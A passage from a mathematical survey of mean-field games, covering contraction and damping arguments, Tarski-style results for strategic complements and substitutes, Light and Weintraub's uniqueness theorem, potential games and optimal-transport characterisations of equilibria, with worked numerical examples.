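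k²γ ∫₀^t E(s, t) ∫_s^T E(s, τ) dτ ds = γ(1 − cosh(k(T − t))/cosh(kT)).

The condition requires the absolute value of this to be less than 1 at all times. It is largest at t = T, so the condition is

|γ| (1 − 1/cosh(bT/√r)) < 1.

(For r = 1, Bensoussan and colleagues give the slightly stricter |γ|(1 − e^{−bT}) < 1.)

If |γ| ≤ 1, the condition always holds. If |γ| > 1, it rules out long horizons and low control costs. As r falls to zero, the left-hand side rises to |γ|, because players with very low control costs stay close to their targets and overreact to changes in the conjecture. With γ = 2 and b = T = 1, for example, r must be above 0.58. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, describe the condition as a limit on how strongly players are coupled, and note that when the condition holds, repeated best response converges from any starting point.

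### Reducing the game to two equations for the means

Bensoussan and colleagues study a broader class of linear-quadratic games. In one dimension, with constant coefficients and no terminal cost, the player's position follows

dX_t = (A X_t + B v_t + Ā ξ_t) dt + σ dW_t,

where v is the control and ξ_t the population's average position. The cost per unit of time is half of

Q X_t² + R v_t² + Q̄ (X_t − S ξ_t)².

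The optimal control is −B/R times the marginal cost of a change in position. Since everything is linear, we can average over players, which removes the noise. Writing η for the average marginal cost, we get

ξ′ = (A + Ā)ξ − (B²/R)η, with ξ(0) given,

η′ = −Aη − (Q + Q̄(1 − S))ξ, with η(T) = 0.

The game has an equilibrium exactly when these equations have a solution, and the equilibrium is unique exactly when the solution is. Finding a whole path of distributions therefore reduces to finding two functions of time.

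One equation runs forward and the other backward, so a solution is not automatic. Suppose A = Ā = 0. If we guess η, solve for ξ, and then solve for a new η, each step integrates over a period of length T. Two guesses at distance d therefore lead to results at distance at most

T² (B²/R) |Q + Q̄(1 − S)| d.

For small T this is less than d, so a short horizon gives both existence and uniqueness. But how short it must be depends on B²/R, which is large when control is only lightly penalised.

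Bensoussan and colleagues remove this dependence by iterating a different map with the same fixed points. They put a guess z in place of ξ only in the terms with Ā and Q̄(1 − S), and solve both equations together. Let Ā = 0, and let ξ and η now stand for the differences between the solutions for two guesses that differ by z. Integrating the derivative of ξη gives

Q∫ξ² dt + (B²/R)∫η² dt = −Q̄(1 − S)∫ξz dt.

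By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root mean square of ξ is at most |Q̄(1 − S)|/Q times that of z. The map is therefore a contraction if |Q̄(1 − S)| < Q, for any horizon and any control cost.

In one dimension, they also show that the equilibrium is unique for every horizon if Q + Q̄(1 − S) ≥ 0. In the game with targets γz_t, this means γ ≤ 1. With γ = −5, players want to be on the opposite side from the average and the equilibrium is always unique, but the condition of Huang, Malhamé and Caines holds only for kT < 0.69. That condition depends on the absolute value of γ, so it is the same whether players avoid the average or follow it.

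With γ = 2, the equations combine to ξ″ = −k²ξ with ξ′(T) = 0, as they did in the quadratic game with infinitely many equilibria. The equilibrium is unique as long as kT < π/2 ≈ 1.57. At kT = π/2, that multiplicity appears if the average starts at 0, and there is no equilibrium if it starts anywhere else. The condition of Huang, Malhamé and Caines covers horizons up to kT = 1.32. It measures the distance between two paths by their largest gap. If we use the root mean square gap instead, the best-response map contracts by the factor

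|γ| / (1 + (π/(2kT))²),

which for γ = 2 is below 1 all the way up to kT = π/2.

In higher dimensions, existence can fail even when players have no preference for imitating one another. Bensoussan and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which S is the identity matrix, so the term Q̄(1 − S) vanishes, but the average affects the dynamics. For some horizon between 0.83 and 0.86, the game has no equilibrium from certain starting averages.

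Hajek and Livesay calculate the critical horizon in a game with two states, where being in a state costs a player the share of the population in the other state. Players pay ½α² per unit of time to switch states at rate α, and they also switch at random at rate ρ. If half the population starts in each state and there is no terminal cost, one equilibrium is for it to stay evenly divided. For ρ < ½ this is the only equilibrium up to the horizon

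T_c = (π − arccos 2ρ)/√(1 − 4ρ²),

and there are others beyond it. T_c is π/2 without random switching and about 2.42 for ρ = ¼. For ρ ≥ ½, random switching is so frequent that the equilibrium is unique for every horizon.

### Small terminal rewards

Possamaï and Tangpi replace the short horizon with a condition on the terminal reward g. They use the *weak formulation*, in which a player's control changes the probabilities of different paths instead of the paths themselves. The state follows dX = σ(b dt + dW), and their theorem assumes the following:

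- Actions come from a compact set, and players control b but not σ.
- Both b and σ are bounded, and b may depend on the distribution of actions but not of states.
- σ is Lipschitz in the player's path. The drift b, the running reward f and g are Lipschitz in all their arguments, except that f need only be locally Lipschitz in the player's action.
- The optimal action is a Lipschitz function of time and of Z, which measures how the player's value responds to shocks.

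Write ℓ_g and ℓ_b for the Lipschitz constants of g and b, and ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value. There is then some δ > 0 such that an equilibrium exists whenever

max{ ‖σ‖ℓ_g²ℓ_b², ‖σ‖²ℓ_g², ‖g‖² } ≤ δ.

The bound is unnecessary if g is smooth enough, and it holds automatically if g = 0. The theorem also guarantees at most one equilibrium if the optimal action is always unique, without requiring Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Games with quadratic costs need stronger assumptions.

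The uniqueness claim appears to be too broad. Suppose players start at 0, choose velocities α_t between −1 and 1, face independent noise, and earn c·h(X_t)·m_t − ½α_t² per unit of time. Here h(x) = tanh x, and m_t is the population average of h(X_t). With g = 0, this game satisfies all the assumptions. If nobody moves deliberately, m_t = 0 by symmetry, so staying passive is an equilibrium. Now take the plan that, if everyone follows it, maximises the expected value of

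∫₀ᵀ ( (c/2)m_t² − ½α_t² ) dt.

If a small group deviates from this plan, the integral changes, to first order, by the same amount as the group's own payoffs. No deviation can therefore be profitable, so the plan is an equilibrium. When c is large, staying passive does not maximise the integral, because it gives zero while a common move to the right gives a positive value. The game then has at least two equilibria, so uniqueness seems to need a limit on how strongly the running reward depends on the population.

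### Investors who compare themselves with others

Campi and colleagues turn to contraction because monotonicity fails in their application. Investors want high final wealth X_T but also dislike deviating from a fraction θ < 1 of the average final wealth m. They maximise the expected value of

X_T − (λ/2)(X_T − θm)²,

and their final wealth must not fall below a floor w. For θ > 0, the Lasry–Lions integral contains −λθ(m₁ − m₂)², which has the wrong sign because investors imitate one another.

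When each investor trades a separate asset, the optimal final wealth is

X_T = max{ w, θm + (1 − hY)/λ },

where Y is a random variable that reflects market prices and h is a number that makes the plan affordable. If we hold h fixed and raise m by d, nobody's final wealth rises by more than θd. The map from the conjectured average to the actual average is therefore a contraction with factor θ, for any horizon. Campi and colleagues then show that exactly one h matches the initial wealth. The same argument works with common noise if m is the average conditional on that noise. For a general terminal cost with derivative k₀ + k₁x + k₂m, the factor is |k₂|/k₁.

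### A unique equilibrium that iteration misses

An equilibrium can be unique even if the best-response map is not a contraction. In the two-road game, let F(t) = 3t² − 2t³ for types between 0 and 1, so that drivers' types cluster around 1/2. The equilibrium condition s = F(1 − s) has the single solution s = 1/2, where the best-response map has slope −1.5.

If all drivers expect an empty bridge, they all take it, and if they then expect a full one, none do, so repeated best response from s = 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Starting from 0.51, close to the equilibrium of 1/2, the next shares are 0.485, 0.522 and 0.466, and they keep moving further away. Every starting point other than 1/2 leads towards the same cycle. The game satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity, so its equilibrium is unique, but drivers can still overreact.

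### Averaging past play

One remedy is to move only part of the way towards the best response. With *damping*, the next conjecture is

(1 − α)s + αΦ(s), for some α between 0 and 1.

The damped map has the same fixed points as Φ. In the cycling example, the slope of Φ lies between −1.5 and 0, so the slope of the damped map lies between 1 − 2.5α and 1 − α, and the map is a contraction for α < 0.8. With α = 0.4 and a starting conjecture of 0, the next three conjectures are 0.4, 0.4992 and 0.5000.

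Guo and Laurière prove a version for many dimensions. Let G(ν) = ν − Φ(ν) be the gap between a conjecture and the distribution it leads to. If

⟨G(ν) − G(ν′), ν − ν′⟩ ≥ m‖ν − ν′‖²

and G has Lipschitz constant M, damping gives a contraction for α < 2m/M². In our example m = 1 and M = 2.5, so this guarantees convergence only for α < 0.32.

In *fictitious play*, players respond to the average of all past play. The newest observation gets weight 1/k in round k, so the steps shrink over time. In the cycling example, a starting conjecture of 0.2 gives averages of 0.896, 0.463, 0.494 and 0.498. According to Guo and Laurière, fictitious play behaves well in some important classes of games, including monotone ones, but has no general guarantee of convergence. Even when the average converges, the latest best response may not. In dynamic games whose transitions depend on the population, the strategy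 recovered from the averaged distribution may not reproduce that distribution exactly.

Damping cannot produce a contraction when players follow the crowd too strongly. Suppose commuters value the old road according to the same F, but the alternative is a bus worth s. Then Φ(s) = F(s), which has fixed points 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of Φ at 1/2 is 1.5, so the damped map has slope 1 + 0.5α there, which is above 1 for every positive α.

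### Smoothing choices with entropy

Players also respond less abruptly if they choose each action with probability proportional to e^{payoff/τ}, a rule known as *softmax*. This rule is optimal for a player who maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of their choice, a term that rewards randomising. The response is unique and changes smoothly with the conjecture, even if there are finitely many actions.

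Take the two-road game in which every driver values the old road at 0.4, so that the best response jumps at s = 0.6. With smoothing, the share on the bridge is

1/(1 + e^{(s − 0.6)/τ}),

whose slope is never steeper than 1/(4τ). For τ > ¼ the map is therefore a contraction. But smoothing also changes the equilibrium. At τ = 0.3, the unique fixed point is about 0.545 instead of 0.6. At τ = 0.05 it is 0.583, which is closer, but the slope there is about −4.9, so undamped iteration no longer converges. Damping with α < 1/3 makes it converge again.

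With n actions in a one-shot game, entropy is at most log n, so no player loses more than τ log n by using softmax at temperature τ instead of a best response. A smoothed equilibrium is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the original game, but it may not be close to every exact one. Guo and Laurière consider a game in which each of two actions is worth β times the share of players who choose it. Everyone choosing the same action is an equilibrium, as is an even split. Under softmax, the slope of the response is at most β/(2τ). This is below 1 when τ > β/2, so only the even split remains.

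## Arguments from order: complements and substitutes

Arguments from order use only the direction in which players respond to the population, whereas a contraction argument needs a bound on how strongly they respond. Actions are *strategic complements* if players want to do more when others do more, and *strategic substitutes* if they want to do less.

The bus line is a case of complements. When the bus is worth s and commuters' values for the old road have distribution function F(t) = 3t² − 2t³, the best-response map is F, as we saw. Since F(s) − s = s(1 − s)(2s − 1), the only equilibria are an empty bus (s = 0), an even split (s = 1/2) and a full bus (s = 1). F is increasing, which alone guarantees a least and a greatest equilibrium.

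### Tarski's theorem

To apply this idea to whole distributions, we need to define when one distribution is higher than another. A distribution *stochastically dominates* another if, for every x, it puts at least as much mass above x. Equivalently, every bounded increasing function has at least as high an average under the first distribution as under the second. Some distributions are not comparable. For example, if half the firms in an industry have capacity 1 and half have capacity 4, this distribution neither dominates nor is dominated by the one in which all firms have capacity 2.

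An ordered set is a *complete lattice* if each of its subsets has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The distributions on a closed interval form a complete lattice under stochastic dominance. Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that if Φ is an increasing map from a nonempty complete lattice to itself, the fixed points of Φ also form a nonempty complete lattice. In particular, Φ has a least and a greatest fixed point.

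To prove that a greatest fixed point exists, let x* be the least upper bound of the set of all x with x ≤ Φ(x). Each such x satisfies x ≤ Φ(x) ≤ Φ(x*), so x* ≤ Φ(x*). Applying Φ to both sides shows that Φ(x*) belongs to the set, so Φ(x*) ≤ x*. Hence x* is a fixed point, and it is the greatest because every fixed point belongs to the set.

These arguments require neither continuity nor convexity. Suppose the bus is worth 1 if at least half of all commuters take it and 0 otherwise, while everyone values the old road at 0.4. The best-response map jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 1/2, but an empty bus and a full bus are both equilibria. The earlier bridge example, in which the bridge's value fell from 1 to 0 at s = 1/2, had no equilibrium. A map from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and only a downward jump can take it from above the diagonal to below without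 meeting it.

The proof also shows how equilibria respond to a change in the game. If the change raises Φ everywhere, more points satisfy x ≤ Φ(x), so x* cannot fall. The same holds for the least fixed point. For example, a subsidy of 0.05 for bus passengers changes the equilibrium condition to s = F(s + 0.05). The least equilibrium rises from 0 to about 0.01, and the greatest stays at 1. The middle one falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, so equilibria between the least and the greatest can move in the opposite direction. Once the subsidy exceeds √3/18 ≈ 0.096, the two lower equilibria disappear and only the equilibrium at s = 1 remains.

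If Φ is continuous, repeated best response from the lowest point converges upwards to the least equilibrium. With a subsidy of 0.1, a bus that starts empty carries 2.8, 4.5 and 5.7 per cent of players after the first three rounds, and eventually carries everybody. Repeated best response from the highest point converges downwards to the greatest equilibrium. If both sequences have the same limit, the equilibrium is unique.

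For games with finitely many players, *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that the same two bounds apply to all rationalisable strategies, those that players could choose if they knew only that everyone is rational. Many learning processes also end up between these bounds.

### One-shot games with complements

Tarski's theorem does not directly cover games with multidimensional actions, because the distributions of actions may not form a lattice. Suppose commuters can own a bus pass, a bicycle, both or neither. In one town, half own both and half own neither. In another, half own only a pass and half own only a bicycle. A distribution that dominates both towns' distributions must give at least half the commuters both items and leave nobody with neither. The other half could all own only a pass, or all own only a bicycle. Each of these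 two distributions is an upper bound, but no upper bound lies below both of them, so there is no least upper bound.

Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative theory of large games with strategic complementarities*, use a theorem of George Markowsky that requires bounds only for sets whose members are all comparable with one another. They assume that the components of a player's action complement one another, and that if a higher action is better than a lower one against some population, it is also better against any higher population. The game then has a least and a greatest equilibrium distribution, even if payoffs jump as the population changes. If players care only about an aggregate, such as an average, one can apply Tarski's theorem to the aggregate instead.

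One application is George Akerlof's model of social distance. Each person chooses a status and loses utility if it differs from the status they aspire to or from the status of people they meet. The second loss grows at an increasing rate with the distance, so when others move up, moving up becomes more attractive. People meet those who are similar to themselves more often, so payoffs depend on who has which status and not just on the average status.

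These results concern equilibrium distributions. For strategy profiles, Yang and Qi (2013), in *The nonatomic supermodular game*, claimed the stronger result that if types and actions are also complements, the equilibria in which higher types take higher actions form a complete lattice. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2015), in *Monotone equilibria in nonatomic supermodular games. A comment*, found an error in the proof. Yang and Qi had assumed that every increasing strategy is measurable, which is true on the unit interval but not for some very long orderings of players, such as the ordinal numbers up to the first uncountable one. The theorem holds if countably many intervals generate the topology on the set of types. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny describe this restriction as significant because much recent work uses saturated player spaces. Another solution is to ignore differences on groups of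 size zero and require only almost all players to optimise, as Schmeidler did.

### Complements over time

Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, apply Tarski's theorem to stationary equilibria. In one of their examples, computer users invest in security, and protecting a machine is worth more when other machines are less likely to infect it. Their general conditions require a higher population distribution to raise the return to higher states and actions. Higher states and actions must also make higher future states more likely, and must reinforce each other in doing so. An equilibrium then exists, and there is a least and a greatest among the equilibria in which players in higher states take higher actions. Both rise if a parameter such as a security subsidy makes high states more rewarding.

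Adlakha and Johari also study players who observe the current population each period and act as if it would never change. If all players start in the lowest state and payoffs and transitions are continuous, the population rises steadily to the least of these equilibria. Suppose a protected computer loses its protection with probability 0.1 each month, and users protect an unprotected one with probability 0.02 + 0.4m, where m is the share already protected. If no computer is protected at first, the share rises to 2, 4.5 and 7.7 per cent in the next three months and approaches 76.5 per cent. It falls to the same level if all computers start protected, so this equilibrium is unique.

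The conditions on transitions are restrictive. If the next state is a sum of the current state, the action and random noise, state and action reinforce each other only where the value of the next state is convex. Adlakha and Johari show that a change of variables often solves this problem when the payoff separates into a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action.

*Markov distributional equilibrium dynamics in games with complementarities and no aggregate risk* (Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues, 2022) covers how the population changes over time as well as stationary equilibria, in which its distribution stays constant. Players share a rule that predicts tomorrow's joint distribution of types and actions from today's, and in equilibrium their behaviour makes the rule correct. There is a least and a greatest such equilibrium. Both can be approximated by iteration,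 and each has a corresponding long-run distribution. In one example, people compare their wealth and consumption with those of a random acquaintance. Each further step behind hurts more than the last, so people who expect others to become richer invest more themselves. The model uses a saturated player space so that the exact law of large numbers applies to individual shocks.

### Why optimal paths move up together

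*Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) treats continuous-time games in which a player's position is a single number. Players minimise costs, and a cost f(x, m) is *submodular* if raising x increases the cost by less, or reduces it by more, when the population m is higher. The cost of the control must not depend on the population, and in the basic model the dynamics must not depend on it either.

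Let X be a player's optimal path against some population, and Y the optimal path against a higher one, under the same shocks. To show that X never lies above Y, let L be the lower of the two paths at each moment and H the higher. The player can follow L or H by switching plans whenever X and Y cross. Against any fixed population, L and H have the same total cost as X and Y, because they consist of the same pieces.

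- Against the higher population, H costs at least as much as Y, because Y is optimal. So L costs at most as much as X.
- By submodularity, the extra cost of X over L is at least as large against the lower population. So L costs at most as much as X there too.
- X is the only optimal path against the lower population, so L = X.

The best-response map is therefore increasing, and Tarski's theorem gives a least and a greatest equilibrium. In one example, players start at −1 and have one unit of time, no noise and a maximum speed of 2. Each player minimises the integral of ½α² over time, where α is velocity, plus the squared distance from their final position to a target. The target is 1 if the population's final average is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, so the objective is discontinuous in that average. If players expect the target to be 0, they finish at −1/3, and if they expect it to be 1, they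 finish at 1/3. Both expectations are correct, so the game has two equilibria.

Dianetti and colleagues note that submodularity is roughly the opposite of Lasry–Lions monotonicity. When one distribution dominates another, a submodular cost makes the Lasry–Lions integral zero or negative. In the earlier quadratic example, the cost (q/2)x² − c·x·m̄ is submodular for c ≥ 0 and Lasry–Lions monotone for c ≤ 0. With q = 1 and c = 2, the least equilibrium puts everyone at −1 and the greatest puts everyone at 1. If c is ½ instead, the two coincide at 0. *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (2022) extends the use of Tarski's theorem to qualitatively different kinds of mean-field games.

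In *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities*, Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024) study firms whose products complement one another. In their numerical examples, a firm that produces x sells at the price D(γm)^ξ x^(−ζ), where m measures average production and ξ the strength of the interaction. They cap investment because otherwise firms might always want to produce more than they expect others to, leaving no equilibrium. Under conditions on the price function, the least and greatest equilibria rise with ξ. Iterating from the lowest and highest starting points, they found a single equilibrium for low and high values of ξ and several for intermediate ones. A negative ξ would make the goods substitutes.

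### Light and Weintraub's uniqueness theorem

With substitutes, the best-response map of the two-road game, F(1 − s), is decreasing, and a decreasing function of one variable has at most one fixed point. A decreasing map on distributions can have more than one, because two distributions may not be comparable. Light and Weintraub find conditions under which the one-dimensional argument still proves that the stationary equilibrium is unique.

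Let Q(x, ν, ·) be the distribution of the next state of a player who is now in state x and responds optimally to the population ν. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The optimal action is unique in every state and for every population.
- For each fixed ν, repeated transitions under Q have exactly one long-run distribution, and the distribution of states converges to it from any start.
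- Q is increasing in x: from a higher state, the distribution of the next state is higher in the sense of stochastic dominance.
- There is a ranking of population distributions that is complete, meaning that it can compare any two of them. Distributions with equal rank give the same payoffs and transitions, and a distribution that stochastically dominates another ranks at least as high.
- Q is decreasing in ν: against a higher-ranked population, the distribution of a player's next state is lower.

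Under these assumptions, there is at most one mean-field equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose that ν₁ and ν₂ are equilibrium populations and that ν₂ ranks at least as high as ν₁. Two groups of players start from the same distribution of states, and one always responds to ν₁ while the other always responds to ν₂. After one period, the second group's states are lower, because Q is decreasing in the population. In each later period, the second group responds to ν₂ again and also starts from lower states, so it remains lower, since Q is increasing in x. The first group's distribution converges to ν₁ and the second group's to ν₂, so ν₁ stochastically dominates ν₂. Hence ν₁ also ranks at least as high as ν₂, and the two have equal rank. Players then face the same payoffs and transitions in both equilibria and use the same strategy. Since that strategy has only one long-run distribution, ν₁ = ν₂.

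In the machine example, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.9, and firms repair a broken one with probability 0.9 − 0.8m. A working machine is always at least as likely to work next month as a broken one, and a higher m never raises either probability. The equilibrium at m = 0.75 is therefore unique, and proving this requires no bound on slopes.

The argument also allows the dynamics to depend on the population, which the standard Lasry–Lions proof does not. Suppose machines break down with probability 0.1 + 0.1m because spare parts are scarcer when more machines are running, and firms follow the same repair rule. The breakdown probability rises with m and the repair probability still falls, so there is again only one equilibrium, now at m ≈ 0.68.

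The theorem does not show that an equilibrium exists, for which Light and Weintraub rely on their existence theorem.

### Capacity competition

In Light and Weintraub's capacity model, a firm in state x sells q(x), which increases with x, at a price P(K) that falls as the industry's total capacity K = ∫ q dν rises. If the firm invests a, its next state is ((1 − δ)x + k(a))ζ, where ζ is a random shock. Because rivals matter only through K, we can rank populations by K. Stochastic dominance cannot compare an industry split evenly between firms of capacity 1 and 4 with one where every firm has capacity 2, but total capacity ranks the first higher because its average is 2.5. A distribution that dominates another has at least as much total capacity, so the ranking satisfies the theorem's requirements.

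A higher K lowers the price and hence the value of additional capacity, so firms invest less and their next states are lower. Firms with larger current states have larger next states. Light and Weintraub also assume that revenue is concave in x and that k is strictly concave and increasing, with k(0) > 0 so that the whole industry can't get stuck at zero capacity. They require (1 − δ)ζ < 1 even for the best shock, which keeps firms from growing without limit. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium.

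The same reasoning covers firms that compete in quality, with a weighted average of quality as the aggregate, and firms that compete in advertising, where they respond to their rivals' spending as well as to their states. In a model of an online market, a seller's state is its average rating and number of reviews. Light and Weintraub show that Q increases with the rating, but they do not show that it increases with the number of reviews. They therefore use a variant of the theorem that requires Q to be monotone in only one component of the state.

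### What remains without a complete ranking

If players respond to two aggregates, we can rank one population above another when neither of its aggregates is lower. This ranking is not complete, so there may be several equilibria, but the proof still shows that none ranks strictly above another.

For example, suppose half the firms make bricks and half make timber, and each firm cares only about the machines of the other kind of firm. If a share m of those machines works, the firm repairs a broken machine with probability 1.9 − 2m, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. As before, working machines break down with probability 0.1. If 90 per cent of brick machines work, timber firms repair with probability 0.1 and half their machines work. Brick firms then repair with probability 0.9, which keeps 90 per cent of their machines working. This is an equilibrium, and swapping the two kinds of firm gives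 another. In a third, about 78 per cent of each kind's machines work. Moving from any one of these equilibria to another gives one kind of firm more working machines and the other fewer.

### How the unique equilibrium moves

Light and Weintraub prove that if a parameter change raises Q for every state and population, the unique equilibrium population cannot fall in the ranking. If the new population ranked strictly lower than the old one, players would move up more often, both because the parameter has changed and because there is less competition. The new long-run distribution would then dominate the old one, contradicting the assumption that it ranks lower.

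This result is useful because, with substitutes, the response to a change opposes its direct effect. Suppose a higher repair cost lowers the repair probability in the machine example by 0.1, to 0.8 − 0.8m. If firms continued to expect m = 0.75, the long-run share of working machines would fall to 66.7 per cent. But firms repair more when fewer rival machines work, so the share falls only to 70.3 per cent in the new equilibrium. The response reduces the effect of the higher cost but cannot reverse it.

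In the capacity model, total capacity therefore falls when investment becomes more expensive and rises when firms become more patient. But the theorem does not imply that the whole distribution of capacities shifts in the same direction. With complements, Adlakha and Johari obtain a shift in the sense of stochastic dominance, though only for the least and greatest equilibria.

### Savings and industries

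In models that go back to Truman Bewley and Rao Aiyagari, households save because their future wages are uncertain. A household's state consists of its savings and its productivity at work. Total savings K are the capital that firms use, and if f(K) is output per worker, the gross return on savings and the wage are

R = f′(K) + 1 − δ and w = f(K) − K·f′(K).

When other households save more, K rises, so the return falls and the wage rises. The equilibrium is unique if households save more when they already have more savings and less when K is higher, and if their long-run distribution does not depend on the initial distribution. Light and Weintraub again need monotonicity in savings but not in productivity, because more productive households may not save more.

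A higher K lowers the return on saving, which makes saving less attractive, but households may save more to make up for the lost interest. Bar Light proved in 2020 that households save less when K is higher if their relative risk aversion is constant and at most one, and if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at least one. Light and Weintraub expect that weaker conditions suffice. They also state, without giving the details, that their approach yields the uniqueness result in Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model of an industry that firms enter and leave.

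Light and Weintraub's remark that Lasry–Lions monotonicity does not hold in their applications seems too broad for the capacity model. For two populations with total capacities K₁ and K₂, the Lasry–Lions integral for payoffs is (P(K₁) − P(K₂))(K₁ − K₂). This is never positive when the price falls with capacity, so the condition holds. But the standard comparison would not prove uniqueness here, because it assumes that both populations start from the same distribution, and two different stationary equilibria start from different ones.

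The Lasry–Lions condition can fail in the advertising model. A firm's demand is a power of its level (its goodwill plus its advertising), divided by a power of the population's average level. If half the firms are at level 1 and half at 9, the average level is higher than if all firms are at 4.5, but the average square root is lower. When demand grows with the square root of a firm's own level, the Lasry–Lions integral for these two populations therefore has the wrong sign. Light and Weintraub's theorem still applies, because it requires only that firms advertise less when the average is higher.

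## Equilibria described by optimisation and by a single equation

The fixed-point condition lets us check whether a given population distribution is an equilibrium. *Characterising* the equilibria means describing them in another way that is easier to solve or analyse, for example as the points that maximise some function or through the solution of a single equation.

### Potential games

Suppose there are finitely many actions and all players have the same payoff function u(a, ν). The game is a *potential game* if there is a function 𝓕 of the population distribution ν whose derivative with respect to the share of players choosing a is u(a, ν), for every action a. If a small share ε of players switches from a to b, 𝓕 changes by about ε(u(b, ν) − u(a, ν)), which is the total gain of those who switch.

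If ν maximises 𝓕, no small switch can raise 𝓕, so nobody can gain by switching and ν is an equilibrium. More generally, the equilibria are the critical points of 𝓕, where no small switch raises it to first order. If 𝓕 is concave, every equilibrium maximises 𝓕, and if 𝓕 is strictly concave, there is only one equilibrium. For a potential game, 𝓕 is concave exactly when the game satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

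The two-road game has a potential even if drivers differ. Let F be the distribution function of types, as before. If a share s of drivers takes the bridge, let these be the drivers with the lowest types, so that the cut-off type is F⁻¹(s). The potential is

J(s) = ∫₀ˢ (1 − r) dr + ∫ₛ¹ F⁻¹(r) dr.

The first integral adds up what the bridge is worth to each driver at the moment of joining, if they join one after another. The second is the total value of the old road to the drivers who stay on it. The derivative is

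J′(s) = 1 − s − F⁻¹(s),

which is what the cut-off driver gains by taking the bridge. It is zero when s = F(1 − s), the equilibrium condition we found at the start. For uniform types, J(s) = s − s² + ½, which is highest at s = ½.

Replacing the bridge with a bus worth s changes the derivative of the potential to s − F⁻¹(s). With F(t) = 3t² − 2t³, this derivative is zero at the three equilibria 0, ½ and 1, negative between 0 and ½, and positive between ½ and 1. The potential is 0.5 for an empty or a full bus and about 0.469 for an even split. The equilibrium at ½ therefore minimises the potential, so looking for maxima would not find it.

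With two actions and a common payoff function, integrating the difference between the two payoffs always gives a potential. With three or more actions, many games have none. Suppose players choose rock, paper or scissors, and the payoff from each action is the share of players it beats minus the share it loses to. If the whole population moves gradually from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, every player gains 1 by each switch, so a potential would have to rise by 1 three times and still return to its starting value. The game therefore has no potential, although its equilibrium is unique, with a third of players choosing each action.

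Guo and Laurière define potential games over time in the same way, for transitions that do not depend on the population. In these games, fictitious play is the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm from 1956, applied to the potential. A best response to the average of past play maximises the linear approximation to the potential at that average, and including the response in the average moves the average a step towards it.

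### Matching types to actions

Blanchet and Carlier (2012), in *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria*, study one-shot games in which a player of type x who chooses action y pays

c(x, y) + V(y, ν).

In one of their examples, people choose where to go on holiday. The first term is the cost of travelling from home x to resort y. The second is the same for everyone at y, and could be

V(y, ν) = f(ν(y)) + ∫ φ(y, z) dν(z) + v(y).

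Here ν(y) is the density of visitors at y, so f measures crowding. The function φ is the penalty for being far from other people, and v accounts for features of the place itself, such as its distance from the sea.

Any equilibrium of such a game matches types to actions in a way that minimises the total of c, given the distributions of types and actions. If players exchange actions in a way that leaves ν unchanged, the total of V stays the same. Each player's original action already minimised their cost, so the total cost cannot fall, and neither can the total of c. Finding the matching between two given distributions that minimises the total of c is the *optimal transport* problem. In the two-road game, this matching puts the drivers with the lowest types on the bridge.

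This gives a condition under which every equilibrium is pure. Suppose types have a density on a region and c is smooth in x. If different actions always have different gradients ∇ₓc(x, y), the optimal matching is unique and gives all players of a type the same action. The condition fails in the street game, where c(i, a) = (a² − i²)² has the same derivative with respect to i at a and −a. This allows an equilibrium distribution in which identical players live on opposite sides of the station.

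To find ν itself, Blanchet and Carlier assume that V is the derivative of some function 𝓔 of the distribution. For the interaction term, this requires φ(y, z) = φ(z, y). They then minimise

W(μ, ν) + 𝓔(ν),

where μ is the distribution of types and W the cost of the cheapest matching. Under regularity conditions on μ and c, every minimiser is an equilibrium distribution of actions. If 𝓔 is convex, the converse also holds, and if it is strictly convex, ν is unique. In the two-road game, the function to minimise is −J.

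This approach also proves existence in games that Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover. A crowding cost that depends on the density at a player's exact location is not continuous under weak convergence, but a minimiser still exists if, for example, f grows like a power of the density.

The wish to be near others can make 𝓔 non-convex. For example, if resorts lie on the interval [0, 1], f(ν) = ν, v = 0 and φ(y, z) = k(y − z)², then 𝓔 is convex only for k ≤ 6. But Blanchet and Carlier prove that the equilibrium is unique for every k > 0 if the travel cost is a strictly convex function of x − y. As with displacement monotonicity, the function they minimise is strictly convex when players move gradually between destinations, even where it is not convex under reweighting.

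They extend the result to several dimensions for c = ½|x − y|² and convex φ, under a condition on f that powers and logarithms satisfy. In that case, a single equation describes the equilibrium. A player of type x chooses y = ∇u(x) for some convex function u. If f is the logarithm and v = 0, substituting the equilibrium condition into the change-of-variables formula gives

μ(x) = det(D²u(x)) · exp( M − ½|∇u(x)|² + x·∇u(x) − u(x) − ∫ φ(∇u(x), ∇u(x′)) dμ(x′) ),

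where M is a constant that makes the total mass one. The determinant measures how much the movement from x to ∇u(x) stretches the population. The unknown distribution ν no longer appears, because u determines it.

A minimiser of this function does not usually minimise players' total cost. In the two-road game with uniform types, the average payoff is s(1 − s) + (1 − s²)/2. Its maximum is 0.667, at s = ⅓, compared with 0.625 at the equilibrium s = ½. Drivers who take the bridge ignore the delay they cause others there. Blanchet and Carlier show how to restore efficiency with a tax. Here, a toll of ⅓ would do so if its revenue went back to the drivers.

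If φ is not symmetric, there may be no function to minimise. Blanchet and Carlier (2014), in *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case*, treat such games by combining optimal transport with fixed-point arguments and ordinary differential equations.

### Exploitability

In any game, with or without a potential, we can minimise the *exploitability* of a strategy, which is the most that a single player could gain by deviating when everybody else uses that strategy. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is an equilibrium. If players have different payoff functions, we can average the loss r(u, a, ν) from Mas-Colell's proof over the population instead.

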